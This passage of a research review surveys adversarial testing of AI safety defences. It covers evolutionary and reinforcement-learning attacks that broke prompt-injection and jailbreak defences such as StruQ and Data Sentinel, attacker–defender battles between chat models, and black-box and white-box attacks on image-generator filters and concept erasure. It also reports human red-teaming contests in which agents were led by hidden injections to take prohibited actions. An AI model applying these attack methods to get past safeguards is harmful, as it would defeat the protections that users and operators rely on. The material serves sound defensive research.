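Evolutionary search keeps good candidate attacks without changing the model that writes them, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write attacks like those that scored well. For reinforcement learning, Nasr and colleagues used an attacking model with no safety training and gave it the method section of each defence's paper. In each session, the model had five attempts at a task and received the target's reply and a score after each one. They ran 32 sessions per task and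 updated the model across them.

- **RPO** had a success rate of 98% under this attack on HarmBench. A white-box attack using gradients reached 96%, so full access to the model gave no advantage here.
- **Circuit Breakers** failed on every HarmBench task.
- **StruQ** failed in every case tested, usually because the attacker's text imitated instructions from the system's operator.
- **Data Sentinel** failed in every case too. The attacker had to make a model that was sorting text by sentiment detect spam, or the reverse, without triggering the detector. The hijacked model was over 80% accurate on both tasks, about as good as a model with no defence.

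The attack on Data Sentinel shows how useful partial feedback can be. At first the detector caught every attempt and all the scores were low. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into a reliable method. The successful text redefined the task's labels but did not change the answer format, so it was hard to distinguish from a legitimate clarification.

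All four reinforcement-learning attacks used the target's probabilities as well as its replies, so someone attacking a commercial chatbot that returns only text could not run them in the same form. The Data Sentinel attacker also received a score based on the secret key that the defence is supposed to hide, although an attacker could get similar feedback by running a private copy with their own key. These results show that the four defences can be broken, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could do it.

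### Whether the budgets are realistic

A developer might object that real attackers have limited computing power, and that a defence can be worthwhile if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. Nasr and colleagues reply that security research normally assumes a capable attacker who knows the system's design. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but breaking good encryption takes more computing power than anyone has.

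The objection also matters little in practice for most of the defences tested by search. On Gemini, the median successful attack took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, whereas GCG normally makes about 256,000 queries to build one short string. An attacker can also develop an injection on their own account with the same assistant, then plant only the finished version where a victim will find it.

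The objection is stronger for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting or PIGuard, where the attack still failed in more than half of the scenarios after 800 queries. It is also stronger for jailbreaks, because the attacker has to send each attempt to the developer's service, and the developer can suspend the account.

### What attackers gain from repeated rounds

More queries give an attacker more chances to get lucky and more information. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios presented at ICML 2026. In one scenario, an assistant uses reviewers' scores to decide which conference papers to accept. The attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviews, and wins if the assistant accepts a paper whose scores are too low.

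The attacker is a language model with up to 15 rounds. In each round, it receives all its earlier attempts, the defending model's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defending model starts each round afresh, as if in a new chat. This method is simpler than an evolutionary attack because it has no pool or selection, but it uses the same kind of feedback.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 battles. Attackers won 0.3% of battles in the first round, 5.1% within five rounds, 9.0% within ten and 11.4% within 15, and the rate was still rising at the end. After 15 rounds, the attackers' success rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. No attack on Opus or GPT-5.4 succeeded in the first round, so a one-round test would have missed their weaknesses.

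If each round had been an independent attempt with a 0.3% chance of success, attackers would have won less than 5% of battles in 15 rounds. For a more direct test, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their history with attackers that could not, giving both 15 attempts. Those that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins to none is still a large difference. The sample is small and covers only three scenarios, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

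Memory helped the defender in another set of battles. Attackers won 57% when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. Their instructions had been written for a defender with no memory. When the instructions were suited to a defender with memory, attackers won only 15%. Services that can link attempts from the same person may therefore be harder to attack, provided the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

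The measured security of a model also depended heavily on the attacker. Opus lost 3% of its battles when GPT-5.4 attacked and 14% when another copy of Opus did. A tester who uses a single attacking model, particularly one that refuses to write some attacks, may therefore miss many weaknesses.

The averages also don't show how much results differed between tasks. In a larger follow-up, Opus lost 30 of 60 battles in a scenario where a coding assistant had to protect a previous user's password, while Gemini lost three. In the conference scenario, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and Opus none. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios after seeing the first results, but the new battles showed the same pattern.

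When replayed without changes, 62 winning sequences of inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. A fixed attack set made from one model's failures would have missed most of the weaknesses that a live attacker found in another model.

A simple defence by Jain and colleagues did well against the live attacker. They added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its material over later additions that contradict it. Attackers using false authority, such as invented reviewer scores, won 23 of 90 battles without the paragraph and none with it. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 battles with or without it. The paragraph did better than the defensive prompts in Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini, but 15 rounds is a much smaller budget than 800 queries, and a longer search might find a way around it.

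Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which participants wrote attacking and defending programs around the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Excluding two defenders that often crashed, attack success rates ranged from 8.5% against the best defender to 32.2% against the worst. More secure defenders were not noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, although the competition measured security and task performance on different scenarios.

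These battles used invented secrets and simulated actions, and the success rates depend on the scoring rules. Counting protected text anywhere in an answer, even inside a refusal, would have raised the total from 108 wins to 152. The comparisons between short and long attacks are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### Defences made by evolution

Developers can use the same kind of search to improve a defence. But they usually have to finish searching before they release it, and an attacker can then look for attacks that the defence misses. The most useful test of such a defence therefore lets the attacker keep searching after the defender has stopped.

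EvoDefense, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, allowed the attacker to do this to a limited extent. A small classifier first labels a request as safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, a guard model writes a summary of the request, a list of its risks and instructions for answering safely, and the main model receives this instead of the original request. Another model scores the answer. If the score is too low, the guard model analyses what went wrong and tries again. During training, Li and colleagues collected better and worse versions of these instructions and trained the guard model to prefer the better ones.

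The first test used attacks built on models without the defence and replayed them with the defence switched on. Across four small open models, success rates of 5% to 73% fell to at most 9.1%. On Gemini-3-flash, rates of about 30% fell to between 6% and 10%. Claude 4.5 Haiku already blocked nearly all the attacks without the defence, which left little room for improvement.

The models appeared to lose little utility. Li and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and this rate fell by no more than about three percentage points for any model. But a modern model can give noticeably worse answers and still beat the old one, so this test could miss a real loss of quality.

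In a second test, AutoDAN-turbo attacked the defended models directly and could revise its approach up to 20 times. It is a newer method than AutoDAN and builds a collection of jailbreak strategies as it works. Without a defence, it succeeded on 31% to 45% of requests. With EvoDefense, it succeeded on 6% to 11% and needed roughly twice as many attempts on average.

The same experiment shows that replayed attacks can make a defence look more effective than it is. Semantic Smooth, an older defence, combines a model's answers to several reworded copies of a prompt. On the open model Qwen-7B, it cut the success rate of replayed AutoDAN-turbo attacks from 39.7% to 19.4%. When AutoDAN-turbo could adapt to the defence, it succeeded on 30.3% of requests, almost the same as the 30.5% it achieved with no defence.

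EvoDefense did much better than that, but the test was still fairly easy. Li and colleagues had trained the defence on AutoDAN-turbo attacks, and 20 revisions is a small budget. A more demanding attacker would target the classifier, since any request it labels safe goes straight to the main model. On attacks built for Qwen-7B, it missed about 15% of those made by PAIR and TAP, two methods that were not in its training data. After Li and colleagues added TAP to that data, it missed about 1% of both. The defence can evidently learn quickly from new attacks, but it needs examples of them first.

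*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to evolution in the usual sense. It evolved a rule that inserts punctuation marks at certain points in every prompt. Like SmoothLLM, the defence relies on small changes disrupting a jailbreak but not an ordinary question. Each candidate rule was a small tree of instructions for which marks to insert and where. The program combined parts of good trees, made random changes, and favoured trees that led to less harmful answers while adding little text.

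The search ran for 105 generations of 50 candidates each and tried every candidate on 230 prompts. That comes to about 1.2 million calls to the target model, but the developer needs to run the search only once. The finished rule needs no extra model calls, and Reš and colleagues used the same rule on all 33 open models they tested.

A judge scored answers from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance with the harmful request. Across 22 types of attack, plus the same requests with no attack, the defence lowered the mean score from 6.65 to 4.48. The share of seriously harmful answers, those scoring 8 or more, fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Scores on harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35 on a scale where 10 is a full answer, but these were all short questions that needed only one reply.

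It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from evolution. Reš and colleagues did not compare the rule with randomly inserted punctuation, and they call this the decisive missing experiment. They also used the same judge to guide the search and score the final test, so the rule may partly exploit that judge's errors.

Reš and colleagues tested only fixed attacks made without knowledge of the defence, and they claim no robustness against attackers who adapt. The defence always makes the same changes to the same prompt, so an attacker who learned its rule could apply it to each candidate prompt in private and keep those that still worked. One attack, a random search for text to add to the request, came close to defeating the defence even without adapting. Its median harm score was still 8 with the defence in place.

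## Tests of image generators

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description. Researchers have tested defences mostly on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. A text encoder, often CLIP, first turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide every step. A developer can therefore intervene before, during or after generation.

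### Three places to stop a picture

Companies seldom publish the details of their moderation, but Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, outline a typical arrangement in which a word filter and then a classifier check the prompt, and an image classifier checks the finished picture. Developers can also use concept erasure, which alters the generator itself so that it can no longer draw a chosen subject.

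Suppose a provider doesn't want its generator to imitate Van Gogh. A prompt filter refuses requests that name him. A checker withholds finished pictures that resemble his work. After concept erasure, the generator accepts the request but draws a landscape in another style.

An outside tester sees a different response from each defence. A prompt filter returns a refusal, usually at once. A checker also returns a refusal, or a blurred picture, but only after the generator has finished, so the delay may show which of the two blocked the request. If both send the same error message after the same wait, the tester can't tell which one did. Concept erasure reveals more because the generator always returns a picture. A landscape with a few swirling brushstrokes, for example, shows an attacker that the last attempt came close.

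Filters and checkers also protect only a hosted service, because anyone who downloads a generator can run it without them. An erasure that changes the weights stays in the downloaded copy.

A checker may cover only one kind of harm. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, sent ordinary harmful requests to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022. With no protection, 69.4% of the pictures for sexual requests contained sexual content. Safety Checker, a picture checker, cut this to 7.8% but left the rates for violence and weapons at 85% and 92%. Latent Guard, a prompt filter, covered more subjects but still let through 21% for sexual content and 39% for weapons.

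### How erasure works

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods by how they change the generator. Some retrain part of it, some calculate new weights directly, and some leave the weights alone and steer the generator while it draws. In their account, retraining usually aims to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\big\lVert N_{\text{new}}(x, u) - N_{\text{old}}(x, h) \big\rVert^2$$

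Here $N_{\text{old}}$ is the original noise-removing network, $N_{\text{new}}$ is the copy being trained, and $x$ is the half-finished picture. The numbers $u$ represent the unwanted text, such as "Van Gogh", and the numbers $h$ represent a harmless replacement, such as "artist". Training continues until the new network's output for "Van Gogh" roughly matches the old network's output for "artist".

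Newer methods often steer instead. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) observe that deleting a forbidden word from an encoded prompt isn't enough, because the encoder has already mixed some of its meaning into the neighbouring words. Stable Diffusion can still draw a nude after "naked" is deleted. They therefore had a language model write many sentences about the unwanted concept, found the few directions in the encoder's output that these sentences had most in common, and removed those directions from every word of every prompt.

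DSS, the method of Gong and colleagues, acts only when it detects the concept. It compares the network's internal numbers with typical values for the unwanted concept and for similar but harmless prompts. If they are closer to the unwanted concept, by a fixed threshold, DSS moves them towards the harmless prompts. For a request that matches the unwanted concept exactly, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, C_S + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, C_B$$

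where $C_S$ stands for the unwanted concept, $C_B$ for the harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ for how strongly the developer wants to preserve the original picture. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the numbers move 80% of the way. With $\lambda$ at 1, they move half the way, and more of the concept may survive.

### Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt

The two best-known black-box tests of image generators date from 2023. Ring-A-Bell is a transfer attack that uses a separate text encoder as the surrogate. It uses pairs of prompts to work out how the encoder represents a concept, then searches for other text with a similar representation. It never queries the target while preparing its prompts. Many generators use the same encoder or a similar one, so the prompts have a good chance of transferring.

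SneakyPrompt queries the target repeatedly and uses reinforcement learning to change parts of the prompt until the target returns a forbidden image. It therefore tests a particular system with its defence in place, including any weaknesses the defence has introduced.

Gong and colleagues used both tests on DSS and eight other defences. Every defence received the same Ring-A-Bell prompts, while SneakyPrompt ran a new search against each one. UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that uses the generator's own calculations to choose a few extra tokens for the prompt, also ran a new search against each defence. The table gives the share of pictures in which an automated detector still found sexual content. ESD, MACE and Co-Erasing change the generator's weights, and the other three steer it.

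| Defence | Ring-A-Bell, same prompts for all | SneakyPrompt's starting prompts, before any search | SneakyPrompt after its search | UnlearnDiffAtk (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.0% | 13.8% | 51.5% | 83.0% |
| MACE | 3.0% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 52.0% |
| Co-Erasing | 3.0% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 50.5% |
| SLD | 25.5% | 15.0% | 69.0% | 37.5% |
| SafeGuider | 3.5% | 3.5% | 36.3% | 26.5% |
| DSS | 2.5% | 2.8% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

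With no defence, the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 97% of the time, so the low rates in the first column are due to the defences. But these rates don't reliably show how well a defence works against an attacker who targets it. MACE and SafeGuider performed equally well against Ring-A-Bell, yet SneakyPrompt succeeded almost twice as often against SafeGuider as against MACE, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded twice as often against MACE as against SafeGuider.

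SLD and SafeGuider did worse against the black-box search than against the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues treat this pattern in image classifiers as a sign of gradient masking. The two attacks started from different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to treat the white-box figures for these two defences as a worst case.

DSS was the best or nearly the best in most of these tests, which its own designers ran. Its results were weaker for some other subjects. With ordinary requests and no attack, it still let through violent content in 35.5% of pictures and weapons in 19%. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack raised the rate for weapons to 39%.

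Gong and colleagues also built three adaptive attacks that use knowledge of how DSS works. The first is designed to keep the request below the detection threshold, the second to hide the concept in directions that the correction doesn't touch, and the third to do both. They call these attacks gray-box because the attacker knows the method but can't alter the running system. The best of the three reached 25.5% for sexual content, 43.5% for weapons and 25.5% for Van Gogh's style.

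The combined attack did worse than the second attack on two of the three subjects, with the same budget. Because it can use both techniques, it should do at least as well as either of the others, so the search probably stopped before it found the best prompts. A longer search might well raise these rates.

### Results for CE-SDWV and CALM

Tu and colleagues tested CE-SDWV with Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, both aimed at sexual content, and took the figures for other methods from earlier papers. The table's last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set, so a lower value is better.

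| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk (white-box) | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 12.9% | 91.6% | 17.5 |
| ESD | 12.3% | 76.1% | 18.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 21.1% | 19.3 |
| SalUn | 0% | 11.3% | 33.6 |
| CE-SDWV | 0.9% | 8.5% | 17.0 |

Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack, never succeeded against AdvUnlearn or SalUn, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against both on a fair number of prompts. A developer who had run only the black-box test would have reported no successful attacks on either.

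CE-SDWV did well on both tests and kept good picture quality. However, Tu and colleagues say they optimised the attack with pictures from the original Stable Diffusion, and they don't make clear whether the attack also took account of the step that removes the concept. If it didn't, the 8.5% is closer to a transfer result than to a white-box one.

*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) presents a third recent method, CALM. It stores matched pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases, identifies which kinds of harm a prompt resembles, and moves only the offending parts towards their harmless partners. On existing benchmarks of attack prompts, CALM cut the success rate from 79.7% to 7.6% for Ring-A-Bell, from 80.2% to 17.6% for UnlearnDiffAtk, and from 96.2% to 18.2% for MMA-Diffusion, another optimised attack. Park and colleagues say an attacker with full access to the stored phrases and thresholds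 would be harder to stop.

CALM cannot be reliably ranked against DSS or CE-SDWV on these numbers. ESD's failure rate under Ring-A-Bell is 11% according to Gong and colleagues, 12% in the figures that Tu and colleagues cite, and 46% according to Park and colleagues. The tests used different prompts and detectors, which can evidently change a rate fourfold.

Most of this work was on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a very old model. Park and colleagues also tested Ring-A-Bell prompts on four newer generators. With CALM as protection, the success rate fell from 70% to 24% on SDXL, from 73% to 43% on FLUX.1, from 39% to 17% on SANA1.5 and from 62% to 19% on OmniGen2. SAFREE, an older steering method, only reduced the rate on FLUX.1 to 72%. Some of these prompts might have worked even without Ring-A-Bell's changes, so the figures don't show how well the attack itself transfers.

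### No evolutionary search on the defended generator

The tests of CE-SDWV, DSS and CALM described here include no evolutionary attack on the defended generator. Ring-A-Bell searches for wording using the text encoder, without feedback from the target. SneakyPrompt uses feedback from the target, and Gong and colleagues ran it against DSS, but Tu and colleagues tested CE-SDWV without any attack that used such feedback.

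This is a gap, even if other researchers have run such tests elsewhere. Search worked well against the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and it should be easy to apply to an image generator, because the attacker can run a detector on each picture and use the detector's confidence as the score. An evolutionary attack would also help to check the white-box results for gradient masking.

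The queries take little computing time. Gong and colleagues report that DSS takes about 2.4 seconds per picture, so the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed would take about 32 minutes on a private copy.

Mustafa and colleagues list several suitable existing attack programs, including a tree search over different wordings and a group of language-model agents that revise a prompt using feedback from a safety classifier.

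### Whether the concept is gone

An erasure method can block the usual way of generating a concept without removing the concept from the model's weights. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept erasure, which aims only to stop a model from producing certain content, from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples.

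A concept such as Van Gogh's style could survive retraining because the formula changes only the network's response to the text "Van Gogh". Other inputs may have led to the same pictures before retraining, and an attacker who finds one can get the style back.

The attack results suggest that image generators often keep the ability to draw content they were trained to forget. Tu and colleagues cite figures in which UnlearnDiffAtk recovered sexual content from ESD on 76% of prompts. In the set-up they describe, the attack adds only five tokens to the prompt. Five tokens can't give a network an ability it lacks, so much of the ability must still have been there.

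Recovering a concept doesn't prove that the original survived intact, because the generator might have rebuilt it from related concepts, much as an artist who had never seen a zebra could combine a horse with stripes. A failed attack doesn't prove that the concept is gone either, since SalUn stopped every Ring-A-Bell prompt but still failed against UnlearnDiffAtk.

CE-SDWV, DSS and CALM leave the generator's weights unchanged, so the concept is still in the model. When Gong and colleagues replayed their adaptive prompts on Stable Diffusion without DSS, between 93.5% and 100% of the pictures contained the forbidden subject. Someone who downloads the generator can run it without the steering.

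Filters miss some of the unwanted pictures in training data, so a model trained on filtered data can still produce them. Tu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion v1.4 with v2.1, which its developer trained from scratch on filtered data. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the pictures from v1.4 and 586 in those from v2.1, only about a fifth fewer. With CE-SDWV added to v1.4, the detector found 84.

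### People as testers

Automated tests find only the harms that their detectors can identify. A nudity detector, for example, won't flag a degrading caricature of an ethnic group. Human testers can notice it, and can also think of requests that a search program is unlikely to generate.

According to Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, the Adversarial Nibbler challenge recruited people from diverse communities to expose weaknesses in text-to-image generators. Lee and Kahng describe it as a response to the limited creativity and coverage of automated attacks. A contest like this can collect pictures that people find harmful but automated checks pass, which developers need to improve the checks.

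Mustafa and colleagues tested plain-language prompts that an ordinary user could write without special tools. Across several styles of prompt, success rates on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen ranged from 49% to 74%.

They also compared their prompts with automated attacks on Stable Diffusion, counting a prompt as successful if at least one of four pictures got past the safety checker. The best style of plain prompt succeeded 67% to 74% of the time, depending on the checker. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 42% to 58% of the time and SneakyPrompt 34% to 45%. The strongest optimised attack did best, at 84% to 90%. If these figures are roughly right, a defence that passes the two standard black-box tests may still fail against someone who patiently tries plain prompts.

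The exact rates may be unreliable. Mustafa and colleagues judged success using existing safety checkers and their own inspection, so they may have counted some pictures that the provider allows. The average for one style of prompt is also ten points lower than it should be given the three results behind it, and four of the rates for Sora, Grok and Qwen can't come from the 150 attempts reported. But an error of ten points would still leave the lowest rate for a commercial generator near 40%.

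### What the protection costs

A defence can score well by ruining the generator's images. In the figures cited by Tu and colleagues, EDiff held UnlearnDiffAtk to a 2% success rate, the lowest of any method, but its FID was 233, compared with 17 for CE-SDWV (lower is better). Images that poor would be useless for most purposes.

Removing more directions with CE-SDWV leaves less nudity in the pictures but lowers their quality. Removing three left 243 exposed body parts in the test pictures, removing five left 84, and removing nine left 62. Across these settings, FID rose from 13.6 to 13.7 and then to 14.2, and faces began to look distorted. Tu and colleagues chose to remove five.

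Erasing one subject can also damage similar ones. In a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, UCE, which calculates new weights directly, removed the target object from 94% of pictures, but a classifier could recognise the other objects in only 39% of the pictures meant to show them. CE-SDWV removed the target slightly less often, from 91% of pictures, but kept the other objects recognisable in 99%.

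The damage can grow as a developer erases more subjects. Gong and colleagues removed the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso one after another. FID on everyday scenes rose from 25 after the first style to 42 after the third with ESD, and from 18 to 21 with DSS.

Steering also slows image generation. Park and colleagues measured 5.5 seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion alone and 7.7 seconds with CALM. STG, another steering method, took 17.7 seconds.

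Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are harder to classify. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen before and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but it also flagged 27% of harmless terms on subjects such as medical emergencies, historical wars and combat sports. The experiment tested the text encoder rather than a filter in use, so the 27% is not a refusal rate for any real service. However, a prompt filter that used the same encoder output would face the same overlap between harmless and unsafe terms.

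This overlap also affects steering methods. Park and colleagues found that the more directions a method removes from every prompt, the more it distorts these borderline harmless terms. Removing only a few directions misses many kinds of harm, because the seven categories they studied have little in common. With CALM, they try to avoid both problems by treating each category separately.

The usual quality tests would largely miss such damage. All three groups measured picture quality on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes such as kitchens, pets and motorcycles. A generator could draw these well and still fail a history teacher who wants a picture of a battlefield hospital. The teacher might not know that a safety measure was responsible, because a steering method returns an altered picture instead of refusing the request, as a filter would.

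## Human red-teaming contests and bug bounties

Human red-teaming is an organised attempt by people to break a system so that its developer learns where it fails. In a contest, participants attack the same targets for a limited time and compete for prizes. In a bug bounty, a company offers to pay people who report a particular kind of flaw.

Simple gradient-based programs fooled image classifiers far more reliably than any person could, so human attackers were of little use. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in security. The best attacks on ordinary computer systems usually come from people who use software tools but supply the ideas themselves. Language models seem to be more like those systems than like image classifiers, and expert humans still routinely attack them more successfully than automated methods do.

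### How the design of a contest affects its result

If one person in 100 can break a certain defence, the chance that at least one of 20 participants can break it is 18%. With 500 participants, it is over 99%. But most submissions will come from people who can't break it, so the success rate per attempt may be tiny even though the defence is almost certain to fall. A large open contest is therefore a good way to find out whether a defence can be broken, but its success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

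Some organisers select their participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for which Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, graded most of the applicants on effort, skill and ethics. Only 183 of those invited became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the defence at least three times. For a test described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI instead used 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD, so the results show what motivated but fairly ordinary people can do.

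Participants tend to do what the prizes reward. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. This encouraged people who had already succeeded to keep submitting shorter versions. Anthropic's bounty paid for an answer once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for anything more dangerous.

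Guo and colleagues set a separate bounty for each combination of a system and a type of task. Each bounty was $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 workers, and they split it among those who succeeded. A worker who succeeded alone would get the full $510, but if all 17 succeeded, each would get $30. Workers therefore had a reason to persist with hard tasks and to keep their methods to themselves.

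Feedback helps human attackers for the same reason it helps a search program. Participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues could see the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and they got an automatic verdict on whether they had succeeded. Anthropic told participants which of their answers had passed the half-way mark, but not the scores, and for most of the programme allowed one resubmission. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous, because a real attacker without expertise couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

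Organisers also decide how much participants know about the defence. Anthropic described its system's architecture to participants. Nasr and colleagues gave the models false names and did not tell participants that a defence might be present, so their results from human testers may understate what an informed attacker could do. However, they recommend that companies give human testers full details.

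The choice of questions can change the result considerably. Anthropic's bounty used ten questions. Over 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest, but only four contained one to the hardest. Ten questions as difficult as the hardest one would have made the same defence look much stronger.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and over 500 people took part. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios like those in the automated search. Only some of the contest scenarios had a defence.

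Nasr and colleagues had also run their evolutionary search on 29 of the same combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the search did better than the other two.

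The comparison between the search and the whole group is lopsided because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario independently, whereas the search was run only once on each. Nasr and colleagues also warn that participants ranged from experts to beginners, that some may have used scripts to send large numbers of submissions, and that people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Comparing the number of attempts is not entirely fair either, because a person takes much longer than a program to write each one.

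The individual comparison is fairer but covers only three people. Together, the results show that a crowd may still break a defence that survives one automated search, but not that a typical skilled person is better than the search.

### When a defence appears to help the attacker

For five defences, Nasr and colleagues also compared success rates with and without the defence on the same pair of tasks. They tested each defence on six models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The table gives the share of submissions that succeeded against two of these models, and the number of models for which that share was higher with the defence than without it.

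| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: without / with defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning: without / with defence | Models with a higher rate under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 9.3% / 23.8% | 4.7% / 7.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Protect AI Detector | 2.9% / 4.8% | 12.8% / 32.5% | 4 of 6 |
| Spotlighting | 28.8% / 43.7% | 10.7% / 21.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% / 3.0% | 5.3% / 12.0% | 3 of 6 |
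| MELON | 2.7% / 0.3% | 5.0% / 2.1% | 1 of 6 |

Attackers had a higher success rate with the defence than without it in 17 of the 30 comparisons. At least two of the defences, PromptGuard and Protect AI Detector, can't have made the models easier to attack, because a filter that only blocks or deletes suspicious text should not make an injection work that would otherwise have failed.

The difference probably comes from who submitted to each version and what they submitted. Participants who had found a working injection on the undefended version could have reused it on the defended one, and those trying to shorten a successful injection would have submitted many similar successes. A success rate per submission can't separate these effects from the effect of the defence. To do that, organisers would have to randomly assign participants to the two versions and count how many people succeeded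 on each.

MELON is the exception, since its rate was lower on five of the six models, falling from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against it. They didn't know how MELON worked, and would probably have done better with the description that helped the automated search.

Three of the defended models have a success rate of 0.0%, which seems to conflict with the claim that participants broke every challenge. The discrepancy may arise because the paper uses two definitions of success. The contest software counted an attack as successful only if the assistant completed both the user's task and the attacker's task, while the main results count the attacker's task alone.

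### The 2025 contest on AI agents

The largest of these contests tested agents, meaning language models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though the assistant had information showing that its user was 14.

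Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The organisers report an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because they count by user session, which can include several attempts. Participants got every model to break its rules on every type of behaviour tested, which is more informative than either rate.

Attacks hidden in material that the agent read did much better than attacks typed into the chat.

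| Type of violation | Typed into the chat | Hidden in other material |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where hidden attacks succeeded almost nine times as often. A developer who tests an agent only through its chat window would therefore miss the more serious weakness. However, participants chose which attacks to try and where, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill or in the scenarios.

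The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, when participants had had weeks to practise and had collected attacks that worked on other models. They warn that this may have inflated the success rate against o3.

The organisers then used a stricter automated judge to select a fixed set of 4,700 successful attacks from the contest, and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour caused violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so the attacks that succeeded on them had transferred from other models.

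Attacks that had worked on the more robust models transferred best, as Ball and colleagues also found for suffixes. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably more secure. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

The contest used models from early 2025, with simulated tools and data. Its scenarios mainly tested whether a model would follow the rules in its instructions, so the contest is strong evidence against relying on instructions and ordinary training alone. It did not test systems that restrict an agent's actions regardless of what the model outputs.

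### Training a model to rank its instructions

Attackers succeeded against every target in both contests, but two developers have reported better results for their own defences. OpenAI's defence is to train a model to recognise which instructions take priority. The model provider's instructions rank highest, followed by the application developer's, the user's, and any text returned by tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. If the developer says never to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

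Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this type. Each task had a high-ranking instruction, a gap for a conflicting message, and a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction. An attacking model without safety training wrote the conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it within a fixed number of tries. The attacks therefore changed as GPT-5-Mini improved, which avoids the main weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified in training on stored attacks. Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao worked on both projects.

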